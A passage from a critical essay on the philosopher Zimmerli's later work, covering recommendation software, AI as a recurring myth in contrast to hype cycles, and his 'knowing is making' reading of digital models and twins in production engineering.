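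He describes how such meaning comes about online. People choose a few pictures or videos from millions and share them, and their friends approve or suggest others. If someone likes ten pictures of cats, the software shows them an eleventh, and their response then adjusts the software. The technology thus helps determine what the group finds important. This example supports placing technology inside the sphere of meaning better than any in Zimmerli's 1990 lecture or his chapter on technical knowledge, though it covers digital media and does not extend to the tractor.

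### Artificial intelligence as a myth

The theme of deception returns in Zimmerli's work on artificial intelligence. TUM-IAS lists his 2025 essay *Artificial Intelligence—Hype or Myth?*, whose subtitle refers to philosophical aspects of an entrepreneurial success story. While a visiting professor in Bonn, he had already given a public lecture with the same main title. According to the PhilEvents announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, he traced a series of hypes back to the "Dartmouth Conspiracy", his name for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched artificial intelligence as a field.

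The consulting firm Gartner draws such hypes as a curve on which expectations shoot up, collapse and recover to a modest level. Zimmerli contrasts these passing hypes with recurring myths, using the philosophy of Hans Blumenberg, who asked why some stories keep their hold on people over centuries. In the lecture, Zimmerli attributes the suggestive power of artificial intelligence to its mythical character, which he explains through analogies and metaphors. He compares AI with two related myths, posthumanism and the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to escape human control.

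Zimmerli calls the idea of artificial intelligence a myth, and myths belong to culture in the narrow sense. One can agree with him and still regard the machines as instruments, so his claim does not amount to the older thesis that technology is culture. His explanation can account for people's faith in thinking machines in decades when the machines did little. But an idea may have mythical appeal and also turn out to work, and this limit matters more now than when he first offered the explanation.

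### Knowing as making in the factory

The clearest link between Zimmerli's later work and the book is the formula "knowing is making". In 2024 he became Philosopher in Residence at TUM-IAS, where his project aimed to understand digitalisation as the main characteristic of "today's technological culture", according to TUM-IAS's *Philosophy of Technology as Philosophy of Digitalization*. That phrase uses the book's vocabulary, but it presupposes the thesis Zimmerli set out to argue for in the book, that technology is culture.

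Zimmerli, in *Beyond artificial intelligence*, his report on the project, says that it dealt with two faults of traditional philosophy of science, its neglect of technology and its neglect of how people actually produce knowledge. He and a group of mostly young researchers wrote a paper, "Knowing as Making", over about a dozen meetings. They apply Vico's axiom about the true and the made to three cases from production engineering:

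- Planners use a digital model to work out how to take apart cars at the end of their lives. People build and update the model themselves.
- A "digital shadow" tracks the energy condition of injection-moulding machines. Here the data flow automatically from the machine to its digital counterpart.
- A "digital twin" supports the reuse of production equipment. Data flow in both directions, so the digital counterpart can also control the equipment.

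Zimmerli concludes that knowledge in these cases comes from digital making, not only from observing or representing reality. On this view, engineering is a science of making in its own right and no longer just applied natural science. The factory cases give some support to his old complaint that talk of two cultures leaves out engineering.

The cases give less support to Vico. The planners made the model, so by Vico's standard they can know it. They didn't make the car, let alone the rust, seized bolts and cheap replacement parts it collected over fifteen years on the road. Someone has to inspect the car to find those. The shadow depends on sensors for the same reason. Zimmerli's "merely" leaves room for observation, but once observation is included, the cases show that making and observing depend on each other, which is a weaker claim than the axiom.

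Zimmerli's report neither mentions the culture thesis nor uses Vico to return to culture, though it could have, since engineers who know their products as makers know them in the way people know language and history. Because he wrote in English, he could hardly draw the distinction between Technik and Technologie. Summing up a round table on imagination, he even describes artificial intelligence as a tool that can expand creativity, although he also calls it an "alter ego" and a sparring partner.

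The same mixture occurs in *Embodied Knowledge* (2025), TUM-IAS's unsigned programme for a July 2025 workshop that included an evening in honour of Zimmerli's eightieth birthday. The programme refers to the "technological culture" of the digital and, a few paragraphs later, describes technology as a tool for developing human potential. Its writers evidently saw no conflict between the two.

Zimmerli has since returned to the formula in a German-language essay, "Wissen ist Machen", due to appear in 2026. According to its subtitle, the essay deals with Leonardo, Bacon and how digital technology fulfils Vico's axiom.
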